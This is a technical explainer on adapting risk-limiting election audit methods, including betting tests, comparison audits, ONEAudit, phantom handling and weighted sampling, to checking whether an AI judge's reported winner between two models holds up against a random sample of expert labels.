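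The stake now tends to shrink. After 1,000 labels with 520 for A, it is 0.09. The bets still favor the gambler slightly, but they are too large for such a small advantage. A win followed by a loss leaves 1.12 × 0.88 = 0.986 of the stake, and winning 52 percent of the bets is not enough to make up for that loss.

The break-even point is a true share of 53 percent, halfway between a tie and the reported result. Below it, BRAVO confirms A only if the gambler has a lucky run. If auditors returned each question to the list after drawing it, then by a standard approximation a little over a third of audits would have such a run at a true share of 52 percent, and the rest would never stop. If auditors didn't return the questions, they would eventually confirm A, but they might collect thousands of unnecessary labels first.

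This weakness matters more for AI judges than for voting machines, because ballot scanners rarely misstate a candidate's share by several percentage points. The earlier judge's agreement rate was 90 percent, so a reported share of 56 percent is compatible with any true share from 46 to 66 percent.

### How ALPHA adjusts its bets

ALPHA, Stark's extension of BRAVO, replaces the fixed reported share with an estimate, η, that auditors update after every label. For values between 0 and an upper limit u, a label with value X changes the stake T as follows:

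new T = old T × [(X/μ) × (η − μ)/(u − μ) + (u − η)/(u − μ)].

As before, μ is the average that a tie would imply for the remaining items. In a comparison of two models, u is 1, so a label for A multiplies the stake by η/μ and a label for B multiplies it by (1 − η)/(1 − μ). With μ = 0.5 and η fixed at 0.56, these multipliers are 1.12 and 0.88, the same as BRAVO's. The general formula also accepts values between the extremes, so auditors can use it for rubric scores, which BRAVO cannot handle.

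Auditors may estimate η in any way they like, as long as they use only earlier labels and keep η above μ. Stark's simulations used a weighted average of the reported share η₀ and the labels so far:

η = (d × η₀ + S)/(d + j − 1).

He also kept the estimate between a floor slightly above μ and a ceiling of u. The value of d reflects how much the auditors trust the report, because the reported share counts as much as d labels. With d = 100 and η₀ = 0.56, the estimate starts at 56 percent. If 520 of the first 1,000 labels favor A, the estimate falls to (56 + 520)/1,100, or 52.4 percent. The multipliers then move closer to 1, to about 1.05 and 0.95, and these smaller bets suit A's true advantage.

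Stark ran 1,000 simulated audits for each combination of true and reported shares, drawing with replacement at a 5 percent risk limit. These are some of the average sample sizes:

| True share | Reported share | ALPHA, d = 10 | ALPHA, d = 100 | ALPHA, d = 1,000 | BRAVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 5,584 | 4,882 | 4,127 | 3,590 |
| 52% | 55% | 5,660 | 4,996 | 4,941 | Over 10 million in at least one run |
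| 52% | 60% | 5,797 | 6,020 | 15,609 | Over 10 million in at least one run |
| 55% | 55% | 822 | 702 | 608 | 598 |
| 60% | 50.5% | 195 | 235 | 426 | 1,529 |

BRAVO needs the fewest ballots when the reported share is exactly right, but at a true share of 52 percent, ALPHA with d = 100 needs only about a third more. ALPHA also avoids the very large samples that BRAVO can require when the reported share is too high. It needs fewer ballots than BRAVO when the reported share is too low, as in the last row, where BRAVO's bets are much too small.

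The difference is smaller when the list of ballots is finite. When ballots were drawn from a list of 20,000, with a true share of 52 percent and a reported share of 55 percent, ALPHA needed between 3,538 and 4,089 ballots on average, depending on d. The version of BRAVO for sampling without replacement needed an average of 6,333.

For an AI judge with no track record on similar questions, a small d seems sensible. A poor choice of d can waste expert time, but the risk stays at or below α because Ville's inequality holds for any bets that auditors fix in advance.

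### A lower bound that auditors can watch

*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) expresses the same family of tests as bets. Each label multiplies the stake by 1 + λ(X − μ), where λ sets the size of the bet. BRAVO's bets in the running example correspond to λ = 0.24. Every λ matches an η in ALPHA and vice versa, so the two methods differ only in how auditors choose their bets.

Auditors can also use the same labels to test every possible value of A's share, as they could with pass-rate thresholds, by running a separate series of bets against each value. The values not yet ruled out form a range, which the auditors can recalculate after each label. This series of ranges is a *confidence sequence*. With probability at least 1 − α, all of them contain the true share. The audit confirms A when the lower end of the range rises above 50 percent.

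A decision-maker can follow this lower end as the labels come in. In one simulated tied contest, the lower end passed 45 percent after 975 ballots and never reached 50. Auditors can also continue after confirming the winner, for example to check whether A's share is above 53 percent, without using up any of the risk limit.

Some bets do not use the reported share. In SqKelly, Waudby-Smith and colleagues divide the initial stake among many imaginary gamblers, each with a different bet size, and give more of it to those who make small bets. Some of the gamblers will be betting roughly the right amount whatever the true margin is. In Stark's simulations with 20,000 ballots, SqKelly needed 587 ballots on average at a 10 percent margin, while the BRAVO-type test with the correct share needed 578. At a 2 percent margin, SqKelly needed 14,255 and the BRAVO-type test needed 7,702.

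Rivest's ClipAudit is another method of this kind, and simple enough for a pocket calculator. If a sampled ballots favor the reported winner and b favor the opponent, the audit stops when

a − b ≥ β√(a + b).

For 10,000 ballots and a 5 percent risk limit, Rivest's simulations put β at 2.77. A single planned look would need only 1.64. *A Unified Evaluation* found that a formula approximating Rivest's values of β led to a maximum risk of 5.1 percent, slightly above the limit. It also found that no method was best for all margins. BRAVO did best when the margin was approximately known, and ClipAudit was a good choice when it was not.

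### Similar tests in AI evaluation

AI researchers have also started to use betting tests, mostly to make decisions rather than to audit reported outcomes. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. Nobody names a winner beforehand, so the method keeps two stakes for each pair of models, one betting on each model, and stops when either stake reaches 1/α. An AI system helps choose the questions, but only human labels decide the bets. In the experiments, this produced good rankings with about 7 to 22 percent of the full labeling budget.

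Their setup also shows why a company should name its winner before the auditors draw any questions. With two stakes, an exact tie gives the test two chances to declare a false winner. The researchers note that raising the threshold from 1/α to 2/α, or from 20 to 40 when α is 0.05, would bring the risk of error back within the limit. An audit of a winner named in advance needs only one stake and can keep the lower threshold.

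*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) applies a fixed-bet test to AI agents that revise their own instructions. Such agents commonly keep a change if it raises their score on a small set of questions. PACE instead uses the questions that only one of the two versions answers correctly. It multiplies a stake by 1.5 when the new version is right and by 0.5 when the old one is, and accepts the change if the stake reaches 20. In trials with small Qwen2.5 models, the usual rule accepted 13 to 21 changes per run when no real improvement was available, while PACE accepted almost none.

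The PACE guarantee covers each proposed change separately, so an agent that tests hundreds of useless changes may still accept a few. The large fixed bets also have BRAVO's weakness. If a new version is better but wins no more than about 63 percent of the questions on which the versions differ, the stake will tend to shrink.

### When to ignore the judge's verdicts

Ottoboni and colleagues point out that polling audits require a paper record but make no other technical demands on the voting system. Auditors of an AI evaluation likewise need the list of questions, the models' answers and the name of the reported winner. They don't need the judge's individual verdicts or any knowledge of how the judge works, so the audit remains valid even if a vendor keeps its judge secret, updates it halfway through the evaluation or fails to store its verdicts.

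The labels also stay useful when the judge changes, because they record the experts' preferences on these questions. If a company replaces its judge and the new one also picks A, the earlier audit still supports the result.

The drawback is that a more accurate judge doesn't save any expert time. If A's true share is 56 percent, the auditors need about 400 labels whether the judge is right 99 percent or 75 percent of the time. This is because a polling audit doesn't use the judge's answers to individual questions, only the winner they produce and perhaps the reported share.

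Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on the margin. At a 20 percent margin, an expert can finish in about 12 hours, and collecting and matching the judge's verdicts may not be worth the trouble. Polling is also the natural choice when the verdicts are missing or the judge is too unreliable for them to help much. But at a 2 percent margin, experts would have to label about 6,000 of the 10,000 questions. If the judge is accurate and its verdicts are on file, auditors can save much of that work by comparing the expert labels with the verdicts one by one.

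## Checking recorded AI verdicts against expert labels

An accountant can check an employee's expense report without asking for every receipt. The employee lists each expense and a total. The accountant checks that the list adds up to the total, then compares a random sample of lines with their receipts. A polling audit is more like ignoring the list and estimating the total from a random handful of receipts.

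A comparison audit checks a sample of the judge's recorded verdicts against expert labels. The auditors only have to show that the verdicts contain too few errors to have changed the winner. If the judge is accurate, this takes far fewer labels than estimating model A's share from expert labels alone.

### The steps of the audit

1. The organizers save one verdict for every item on the list, in a file that nobody can alter unnoticed.
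2. The auditors add up the saved verdicts and check that they produce the reported winner.
3. The auditors draw items at random.
4. Experts label these items without seeing the AI verdicts, which might sway them.
5. The auditors compare each label with the saved verdict and update the test.
6. They confirm the outcome when the stake reaches 1/α, and draw more items until then.

The second step is easy to forget. Suppose the saved verdicts are all correct and show a tie, but a spreadsheet error leads someone to announce that A won. Experts would agree with every verdict they checked, and the announcement would still be wrong. Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* notes that outsiders can verify that a comparison audit did not stop too early only if they can confirm that the records add up to the reported result and can see the records for the audited ballots.

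### Why the verdicts must be frozen before the draw

*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) describes AI judges as returning different verdicts when the prompt is reworded or the same judge runs again. An evaluation may therefore have several sets of verdicts, and auditors must check the set that produced the reported outcome.

Suppose 900 of the judge's 1,000 errors in the running example favored A, so B really won. After the draw, an engineer runs the judge again on the sampled questions and keeps the new verdicts wherever they match the experts' labels. The errors disappear from the sample but remain in the count, and the audit may wrongly confirm A as the winner. A similar problem can arise without dishonesty if the software generates verdicts on request instead of storing them, because the auditors will then compare the labels with verdicts that nobody counted.

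To prevent this, the organizers can publish a cryptographic hash of the file before anyone rolls the dice. A hash is a short string computed from the file, and changing even one verdict would almost certainly change it. Organizers who want steadier verdicts can run the judge five times per question and record the average, such as 0.8 if A wins four times, before they freeze the file. They must then compute the reported outcome from these averages.

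The order of the steps also keeps tuning from biasing the error measurement. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns researchers never to adjust a judge on the same items they use to measure its errors, because the judge will look better on those items than on the rest. Even changing the prompt after glancing at a few disagreements counts as adjusting the judge. In a comparison audit, developers may tune the judge however they like before the freeze, even on questions from the list, because the auditors draw a fresh sample afterwards.

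### Measuring the errors

The *overstatement* of an item is the amount by which its record favors the reported winner more than the expert label does:

ω = A(record) − A(label),

where A( ) is the assorter, which for "A beats B" turns a judgment for A into 1 and one for B into 0. The reported outcome is right exactly when the average overstatement is below v/2, half the margin. In the running example v is 0.12, so the average must be below 0.06, which matches the earlier limit of 600 net errors in 10,000.

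Stark turns this condition into another assertion about an average. Let u be the largest value the assorter can take, which is 1 here. Each item then gets the value

(1 − ω/u)/(2 − v/u),

and the average of these values is above one half exactly when the reported outcome is right. In the running example, the bottom of the fraction is 1.88.

| Record | Expert label | Overstatement ω | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
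| A | A | 0 | 0.532 |
| B | B | 0 | 0.532 |
| A | Draw | ½ | 0.266 |
| A | B | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | −1 | 1.064 |

The new values are bounded and their average must exceed one half, so the betting tests from polling audits also work here. Stark points out that ALPHA, which adjusts its bets as labels arrive, can be used unchanged.

The method depends on a limit to the error in any single item. An assorter gives a label at least 0 and a record at most u, so ω cannot exceed u and the new value cannot fall below 0. The auditors therefore know the most they can lose on any item and can choose bets that never push the stake below zero, as Ville's inequality requires. The limit also makes a clean sample informative. No single verdict can shift A's lead by more than two, so the outcome can be wrong only if at least 600 verdicts are wrong, and a sample is unlikely to miss all of them.

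### When the judge makes no errors

If the auditors bet as much as the rules allow, each agreement multiplies the stake by 0.532/0.5, or about 1.064. After 49 agreements in a row, the stake passes 20 and the audit confirms A, whereas the polling audit needed about 416 labels.

The sample size of 49 comes from the risk limit. If A did not really win, at least 6 percent of the verdicts wrongly favor A. The chance that 49 random draws miss all of them is at most 0.94 to the 49th power, or 4.8 percent, just below the limit.

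In general, a clean sample must contain about

n ≈ 2 ln(1/α)/v

items. The polling formula has v² in place of v. Halving the margin only doubles the sample here, so comparison saves the most in close contests. At a 2 percent margin, 299 agreements are enough, while polling needs about 15,000 labels from a very large list.

However, betting the maximum is reckless. If experts prefer B on an item that the judge gave to A, the stake falls to 0 and no later agreement can restore it. The auditors would then have to go on to a full expert review, even if A won easily.

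In practice, auditors therefore bet less and check more items. Suppose they risk half the stake on each item. An agreement then multiplies the stake by 1.032, so a clean audit takes 96 checks instead of 49. A verdict wrongly given to A halves the stake, and the auditors need about 22 further agreements to recover the loss. A verdict wrongly given to B multiplies the stake by 1.56. Election auditors can bet much closer to the maximum because scanners are so accurate. For a 5 percent margin, *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* (Stark, 2023) gives a sample of about 125 ballots by a standard method if the machine count is exactly right. Betting the maximum would require 119.

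### How the judge's errors raise the cost

AI judges disagree with experts far more often than scanners disagree with hand counts, which removes much of the advantage of comparing.

A short calculation shows how much. Once errors are fairly common, the sample an audit needs is roughly proportional to the variance of the numbers it averages, divided by the square of the true margin. In a polling audit of a close contest, each label is 0 or 1 with nearly equal probability, which gives a variance of about ¼. In a comparison audit, the auditors average overstatements. If the judge reverses a share e of the items, half in each direction, the overstatement is 1 or −1 with total probability e and 0 otherwise, so its variance is e. Dividing e by ¼ gives

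comparison sample ≈ 4e × polling sample.

If the judge reverses 10 percent of the items, the audit needs about 0.4 × 416, or 166 checks. At 25 percent the factor is 1, so the comparison saves no checks. Above 25 percent, the auditors would need fewer checks if they ignored the verdicts.

This is an approximation derived from the betting formula, and nobody has tested it in real audits of AI judges. It gives too small a sample when e is less than about half the margin, because no audit can finish with a smaller sample than a clean one. It also somewhat underestimates the sample for wide margins, where the best bets are large and a single reversal sets the audit back further. The next table avoids both problems by finding the best constant bet directly, for a 5 percent risk limit and a very large list.

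| Margin | Comparison, no errors | Comparison, 10% of items reversed | Polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29 | 75 | 150 |
| 12% | 49 | 186 | 416 |
| 5% | 119 | 982 | 2,397 |
| 2% | 299 | 6,015 | 14,979 |

When the AI judge's verdict is the opposite of the expert label on 10 percent of the items, the number of expert labels needed again grows with the inverse square of the margin. At a 2 percent margin on a list of 10,000 questions, experts would have to label about 3,800, compared with 6,000 for polling. Using the verdicts of a judge that errs this often reduces the labeling by a third or more, but a close contest still requires many labels.

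When errors favor one model, the true margin also differs from the reported one. If the judge wrongly gave 700 questions to A and 300 to B, A's true lead is only 4 percent. On a very large list, a comparison audit would need roughly 1,500 checks and a polling audit about 3,700. The comparison audit still needs only about 0.4 times as many checks as the polling audit, but both need many more than expected from the reported margin.

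For pass rates, a comparison audit can need more checks than a polling audit. Suppose a model must pass more than 90 percent of its tests and truly passes 93 percent, and the judge is wrong on 10 percent of the answers, wrongly passing as many as it wrongly fails. The comparison audit then needs about 690 checks and the polling audit about 540, because most expert labels are passes and so vary less from item to item than the judge's errors do.

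### How much any judge can save

A better statistical method cannot remove this problem entirely. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, asked how far an AI judge can reduce the number of true labels needed to estimate a model's score. They considered every method that is unbiased, meaning right on average, and that combines a random sample of true labels with any number of AI verdicts. For yes-or-no verdicts, they proved that the saving is at most a factor of

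1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels.

They then proved that ρ² is at most one half whenever the judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds. In that case, the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed, however many verdicts it gives. The pass-rate example meets this condition, since the judge agrees with experts on 90 percent of the answers and the model passes 93 percent. The condition is also likely to hold when developers use an existing model to evaluate a better new one on a task that is as hard to judge as to do.

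The running example does not meet the condition, because the judge agrees with experts 90 percent of the time and A wins only 56 percent of the questions. If the judge's errors are balanced, ρ² is about 0.64 and the general limit is a factor of 2.7, which would reduce 416 labels to about 150. This limit applies to the precision of an estimate, not to when an audit can stop, so it is only a guide for audits. But the 186 checks in the table suggest that plain comparison already achieves most of the possible saving here.

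Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings on real benchmarks. The factor stayed below two on multiple-choice questions, except when leading models of the time judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. It always stayed below two on a test of chatbot answers. They expect larger savings where judging is much easier than doing the task, or where a strong judge evaluates a weak model.

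High agreement with experts doesn't alone guarantee that an AI judge will reduce the number of expert labels needed. Suppose experts would pass 95 percent of a model's answers, and the judge passes a random 95 percent. The judge will agree with the experts 90.5 percent of the time, but its verdicts contain no information about which answers are good.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, studied a different correction, which uses human labels to estimate how often the judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones, then adjusts its overall pass rate for those errors. By their formula, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the correction to beat using the human labels alone. At 90 percent accuracy, the correction is better if the true pass rate is between 17 and 83 percent.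 None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

Comparison audits break even at 75 percent agreement in a close contest, so the 85 percent threshold does not apply to them. The correction by Lee and colleagues is designed to work even if the share of good answers differs between the labeled items and the items under evaluation, but this makes it somewhat less precise. An audit doesn't need this protection because it draws its labeled items at random from the list it is checking.

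Arawjo offers practical thresholds based on simulations. A judge with a ρ² of 0.4 makes each human label worth about 1.5, and a judge below 0.2 is not worth using. Arawjo also gives a formula for planning:

effective labels = n/(1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)),

where n is the number of human labels and N the number of items. In the running example, 155 labels would be worth about 415. The intervals and tests in both studies rest on approximations and simulations, and auditors cannot simply repeat them after every label. A comparison audit's risk limit holds exactly, whenever the auditors stop.

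In all these methods, humans label a random sample of items that the AI has already judged. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, treats this as a two-stage sampling design and shows that a study is more efficient when it collects more human ratings where the AI ratings predict them poorly.

### When only subtotals are available

Some organizers don't keep a verdict for each item. A vendor might test 100 topics with 100 questions each and report only how many questions A won in each topic. Election officials often have the same problem with older machines, which may report only a subtotal for each precinct.

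The traditional solution is *batch comparison*. Auditors draw whole batches, count every ballot in them by hand and compare the results with the reported subtotals. The larger the batches, the more work this takes. For a 1 percent margin in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues cite estimates of more than 500,000 ballots for batch comparison and about 1,200 for comparing individual ballots. In the vendor's case, experts would have to label every question in dozens of topics, which would take several thousand labels, compared with about 400 for a polling audit.

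ONEAudit, the method in Stark's 2023 paper, avoids labeling whole batches. The total overstatement is the total of the records minus the total of the labels, so sets of records with the same total have the same total overstatement. Auditors may therefore invent the missing records, as long as they add up to the reported subtotals. Stark gives each ballot the average of its batch. If A won 90 of the 100 questions in a topic, each of those questions gets a record of 0.9. Auditors then draw individual questions. An expert label for A gives an overstatement of −0.1, and a label for B gives 0.9.

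Stark's example is an election with 20,000 ballots and a 5 percent margin. Half the ballots have their own records, and the other half come from ten precincts that reported only subtotals. Five precincts favor one candidate and five favor the other, by either 900 to 100 or 990 to 10. These are the expected samples at a 5 percent risk limit:

| Method | Precincts split 900 to 100 | Precincts split 990 to 10 |
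|---|---|---|
| Comparison with a record for every ballot | 125 | 125 |
| ONEAudit | 800 | 170 |
| Polling | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Batch comparison | 7,250 | 5,300 |

ONEAudit works best when the batches are lopsided in different directions, because an average record is then close to most of the ballots it stands for. Topics in an AI evaluation could be lopsided in this way if the two models have different strengths. Suppose A wins 90 percent of the coding questions and 22 percent of the writing questions, with equal numbers of each. A's overall share is again 56 percent, and if the subtotals are accurate, an audit with average records would need roughly 220 labels instead of 416. If A won 56 percent in every topic, the subtotals would not help, and the audit would be equivalent to polling, as Stark proves for records derived from the overall totals.

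Auditors can still use an unreliable judge if they move every record part of the way toward the reported average, which leaves the total unchanged. With a judge that reverses a quarter of the items, they might count each verdict for A as 0.78 instead of 1 and each verdict for B as 0.28 instead of 0. The overstatements are then smaller on average, and the audit needs about a quarter fewer expert labels than polling, whereas plain comparison saved none. The auditors must choose how far to move the records before they draw the sample, perhaps based on the judge's accuracy on earlier questions. *DIAL* (2026) applies a similar principle to estimating human preferences between models, relying less on the AI's preferences when they predict people's preferences poorly.

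### Missing items

Some verdicts may be missing from a file because the judge timed out, refused to answer or returned text that the software cannot read. Dropping these items is risky because the gaps may not be random. If the judge tends to time out on long answers and B writes longer ones, the missing questions may be mostly ones that B won.

*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (Bañuelos and Stark, 2012) solved the corresponding problem for lost ballots. Auditors add a placeholder, or "phantom", for every item that should exist but doesn't appear in the records. If they draw a phantom, they assume the worst about it, which turns it into an "evil zombie". They don't have to find the missing items or adjust the reported margin.

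In Stark's later version, an item with no record counts as a draw in the reported result, and the auditors treat its label as a vote for the loser, B, so its overstatement is ½. If a record exists but experts cannot label the item, perhaps because someone deleted the answers, the auditors again assume a label for B. The overstatement is 1 if the record favors A and 0 if it favors B. If organizers counted a verdict but withhold its record, for instance to protect customer data, the auditors assume the record favored A.

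This is safe because the auditors are in effect sampling from a pessimistic version of the list, in which every missing item counts against A. If A wins on that list, A also wins on the real one.

The number of extra labels the audit needs depends on how many verdicts are missing. Suppose A wins 5,550 questions and B wins 4,350, with 100 verdicts missing. A's reported lead is still 12 percent of the 10,000 questions, but it falls to 11 percent on the pessimistic list. If the judge errs as often as the running example's, the audit needs about a fifth more labels.

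The auditors still need an upper limit on the number of items. Suppose the organizers have 10,000 verdicts but know only that the evaluation had at most 12,000 questions. The 2,000 possible missing items could overturn a lead of 1,200, so Bañuelos and Stark would want an investigation before any sampling. They advise the same if there are more ballots than voters could have cast. The equivalent in an AI evaluation is 10,200 verdicts on 10,000 questions, which probably means that the software counted some questions twice.

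Duplicate item numbers can also hide errors. Suppose two questions share the number 417, and the file contains a verdict for a question 9,314 that doesn't exist. If auditors draw questions and look up the verdicts by number, they will never check the verdict for 9,314, which could be an invented win for A. Fuller and colleagues show that duplicates are harmless if auditors draw from the list of recorded verdicts instead. They may then draw the verdict for 9,314, find no matching question, and count it as an error in A's favor.

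## Using AI scores to choose what experts check

In the audits described so far, every question has the same chance of selection. This wastes expert time if the judge's errors cluster in one part of the list, because experts then mostly check verdicts that are almost certainly right. An AI system could score each question by how likely the judge is to have erred, and auditors could select high-scoring questions more often. These scores are also unverified, but statisticians have worked out how to use them so that bad scores increase the number of labels needed without raising the risk of confirming a wrong outcome.

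### Auditing a company's accounts

*Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents such a method for accountants. An auditor wants to know what share of a company's reported money is misstated, and can find the true value of any transaction by checking its paperwork. An AI system predicts the misstatement in each transaction, but it was trained on data from other companies or earlier years, so nobody knows how accurate it is on these books.

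Transactions, unlike votes, don't count equally. Let w be a transaction's share of the total reported value, and f the misstated fraction of its own value, between 0 and 1. The misstated share of the whole ledger is

m* = sum of w × f over all transactions.

The auditor gives each transaction a selection probability q, draws one, establishes its f and computes the payoff

Z = f × w/q.

Statisticians call the division by q *inverse-probability weighting*. It makes up for the unequal chances, since doubling a transaction's chance of selection halves its payoff. The average payoff is

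sum of q × (f × w/q) = sum of w × f = m*.

The selection probabilities cancel, so the estimate from each draw is right on average even if the auditor based the probabilities on a very inaccurate AI prediction. The probabilities do affect how much the estimate varies from draw to draw. In this invented ledger, the true misstated share is 18 percent.

| Reported value | f | Z, equal chances | Z, chances proportional to value | Z, chances proportional to misstated amount |
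|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| $20,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| $15,000 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| $5,000 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.18 |

In the last column, every payoff equals the right answer. The auditor can't draw this way because the misstated amounts are unknown, but can use a good AI prediction s in place of f and draw with chances proportional to w × s. Without a good prediction, the auditor can draw in proportion to w alone.

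The payoffs then feed a betting test like those in polling audits. To test a candidate value m, the auditor subtracts the misstatements found so far, which leaves r = m − (sum of w × f over the examined transactions). A stake that starts at 1 changes after each draw:

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(Z − r)].

Here λ is the size and direction of the bet. The current interval consists of the values of m whose stakes have stayed below 1/α, as in the confidence sequences for polling audits.

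### Scores of unknown quality

An auditor who draws transactions in proportion to w × s has to know the largest possible payoff to choose bets that never push the stake below zero. If the AI system predicts almost no misstatement in a transaction that is badly wrong, q is tiny and the payoff is very large. Shekhar and colleagues therefore recommend this method only when the auditor knows a limit on the prediction's relative error, such as 10 percent. If that limit is false, the auditor may bet too much and lose the guarantee. Assuming the worst about the prediction keeps the guarantee, but makes the bets so small that the interval hardly narrows.

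For predictions of unknown quality, the auditor can leave the draw alone and use the score to adjust the payoff. The adjustment is a *control variate*:

U = (score of the drawn transaction) − (average score to expect from the draw).

The auditor knows every score and every selection probability, so they can calculate this average directly. U averages zero whether the scores are accurate or random, so replacing Z with Z + βU keeps the bets fair. The auditor estimates β from earlier draws. If high scores have gone with high payoffs, β is negative, and the adjustment reduces the effect of happening to draw a bad transaction. For example, if the drawn transaction's score is 0.20 above average and β is −0.8, a payoff of 0.28 becomes 0.12. If the scores have had no relation to the payoffs, β stays near zero and the scores have little effect.

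In simulated ledgers of 200 transactions, the goal was an interval 5 percentage points wide at 95 percent confidence. The betting test alone required checking every transaction when each was equally likely to be drawn, but fewer when the chance of being drawn was proportional to value. Using predictions within 10 percent of the truth to help set those chances reduced the number of checks further. Control variates reduced it more when the scores tracked the misstatements more closely, and made little difference when the two were nearly unrelated. Shekhar and colleagues found the same pattern in records of house sales, where the correlation between score and misstatement was about 0.71 with one predictor and 0.82 with another. The sale prices were real, but the researchers generated the misstatements with a machine-learning model.

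### From an interval to an outcome

This financial audit stops when its interval is narrow enough, wherever the interval lies. An election audit tests an outcome, so it can stop as soon as the interval lies entirely on one side of a threshold. Suppose a company claims that at most 10 percent of its reported money is misstated. An interval from 1 to 9 percent confirms the claim, and one from 12 to 17 percent refutes it. An interval from 7 to 12 percent is narrower than the first but leaves the claim undecided because it includes values on both sides of 10 percent.

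Shekhar and colleagues sketch a test of such a claim in an appendix, but their rule ends the audit early only when the interval lies above the threshold, which means the ledger has failed. To follow the election model, the auditor would pass the ledger early if the interval fell below the threshold, and otherwise examine everything. A bad ledger would then pass with probability at most α.

The same method works for AI verdicts. Each question has the same weight, the overstatement replaces f, and the threshold is half the margin.

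### Checking hard questions more often

In the running example, model A beats model B by 5,600 to 4,400 and the judge is wrong on 1,000 questions, half in each direction. Suppose a second AI system marks 2,000 questions as hard, including 900 of the ones the judge got wrong. The auditors send 60 percent of their draws to the hard questions. Each hard question then has three times its usual chance of selection, so its overstatement is multiplied by one third. Each easy question has half its usual chance, so its overstatement is doubled.

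Without weights, the sample would put the judge's error rate at about 27.5 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. Hard questions it got wrong make up 27 percent of the draws, and easy ones it got wrong make up 0.5 percent. Weighting the hard questions by 1/3 and the easy ones by 2 gives the true rate, 27/3 + 0.5 × 2 = 10 percent.

The next table gives approximate sample sizes for a 5 percent risk limit and a very large list with the same proportions, calculated with the best constant bet. In the last column, the judge errs on 10 percent of both groups, so the marks are useless.

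| Margin | Equal chances | Useful marks | Useless marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 186 | 149 | 326 |
| 2% | 6,015 | 3,090 | 10,050 |

Useful marks halve the work in the close contest, and useless ones increase it by two thirds. The saving is smaller at the 12 percent margin because an error on an easy question now counts double, so the auditors must make smaller bets. The risk limit is 5 percent in every column.

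### A test with several AI judges

*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines unequal chances and control variates in a method called AAELI. Several AI judges score every item as it arrives. The software uses these scores and all earlier human labels to calculate the probability of asking a person to label the item, which never falls below a fixed floor. The software then randomly decides, with that probability, whether to ask. The method weights each human label by the inverse of the probability of asking for it and uses the judges' scores as control variates.

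At first, all items have the same chance of being checked by an expert. Once 30 labels are available, the software estimates which items have the least predictable human labels and gives those a higher chance. The proof that the weighted labels are right on average does not assume that the AI judges are unbiased, well calibrated or independent of each other.

One experiment measured how often the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with human voters on 10,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, using scores from three cheaper models. AAELI needed about 870 human labels on average for a 95 percent interval of width 0.10, while the strongest rival method, RASI, needed about 1,100. The true agreement rate was about 62 percent, and an interval from 57 to 67 percent would show that the model agrees with voters more than half the time, but not that it does so more than 60 percent of the time. At the same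 width, AAELI needed 483 labels against 566 for estimating the political leaning of news articles, and 616 against 742 for estimating the share of misinformation among headlines.

Gao and colleagues also simulated three kinds of bad judges:

- **Biased judges.** They shifted every judge's scores upward, far enough to turn a score of 50 percent into 82 percent.
- **Correlated judges.** They raised the correlation between the judges' errors from about 0.16 to 0.82.
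- **A shared failure.** On about 8 percent of the items, they reversed how all the judges responded to a hidden factor that influenced the human labels, so the judges tended to go wrong together.

The intervals achieved the guaranteed coverage in all three simulations, and AAELI still needed the fewest labels. The coverage is good evidence that the guarantee doesn't depend on the judges, though it mostly confirms what the proof implies. The simulations assumed the human labels were correct, so they can't show what happens when people make the same mistakes as the judges.

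### How much the choice of items saves

Most of AAELI's advantage may come from the control variates. In a simulation that changed only the selection rule, choosing items AAELI's way took 10.4 percent fewer labels than giving every item an equal chance of being chosen. When the researchers instead kept the chances equal and changed only how the scores entered the calculation, AAELI needed 36 percent fewer labels than a standard method.

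In the same simulation, sending people the items on which the AI judges disagreed did markedly worse than giving every item an equal chance of being checked. Judges may disagree about an item whose human label is easy to predict from their combined scores, and agree about one on which people are split. Checking the items whose average AI score was near the middle of the scale did about as well as equal chances.

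Kim also finds modest savings from unequal sampling. If AI ratings explain 80 percent of the variation in human ratings for one type of item and 10 percent for another, sampling the two types at different rates reduces the number of human reviews by up to 12.9 percent. If those figures are 60 and 30 percent, the reduction is barely 2 percent.

Dividing expert checks poorly among score groups can produce a larger error than ignoring the scores. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on 8,000 exam questions from 200 checked answers, after grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence. The typical error was 2.46 percentage points when each group received checks in proportion to its size, and 4.56 points when every group received the same number. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have an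 error of about 2.8 points. Some groups contained few answers, so equal allocation used many of the checks on a small part of the list. The method did not require accurate confidence figures, because the checks within each group were random.

### Why AI scores alone cannot settle the outcome

A company that wants to spend less on expert checks cannot always replace them with more AI scores, however many it collects. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Best Arm Identification with LLM Judges and Limited Human Audits*. In their example, an AI judge gives each of two options a score of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. Experts might rate the first option 0.6 on average and the second 0.4, or the reverse. The AI scores would have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule that uses only those scores must choose the wrong option at least half the time in one of the two cases.

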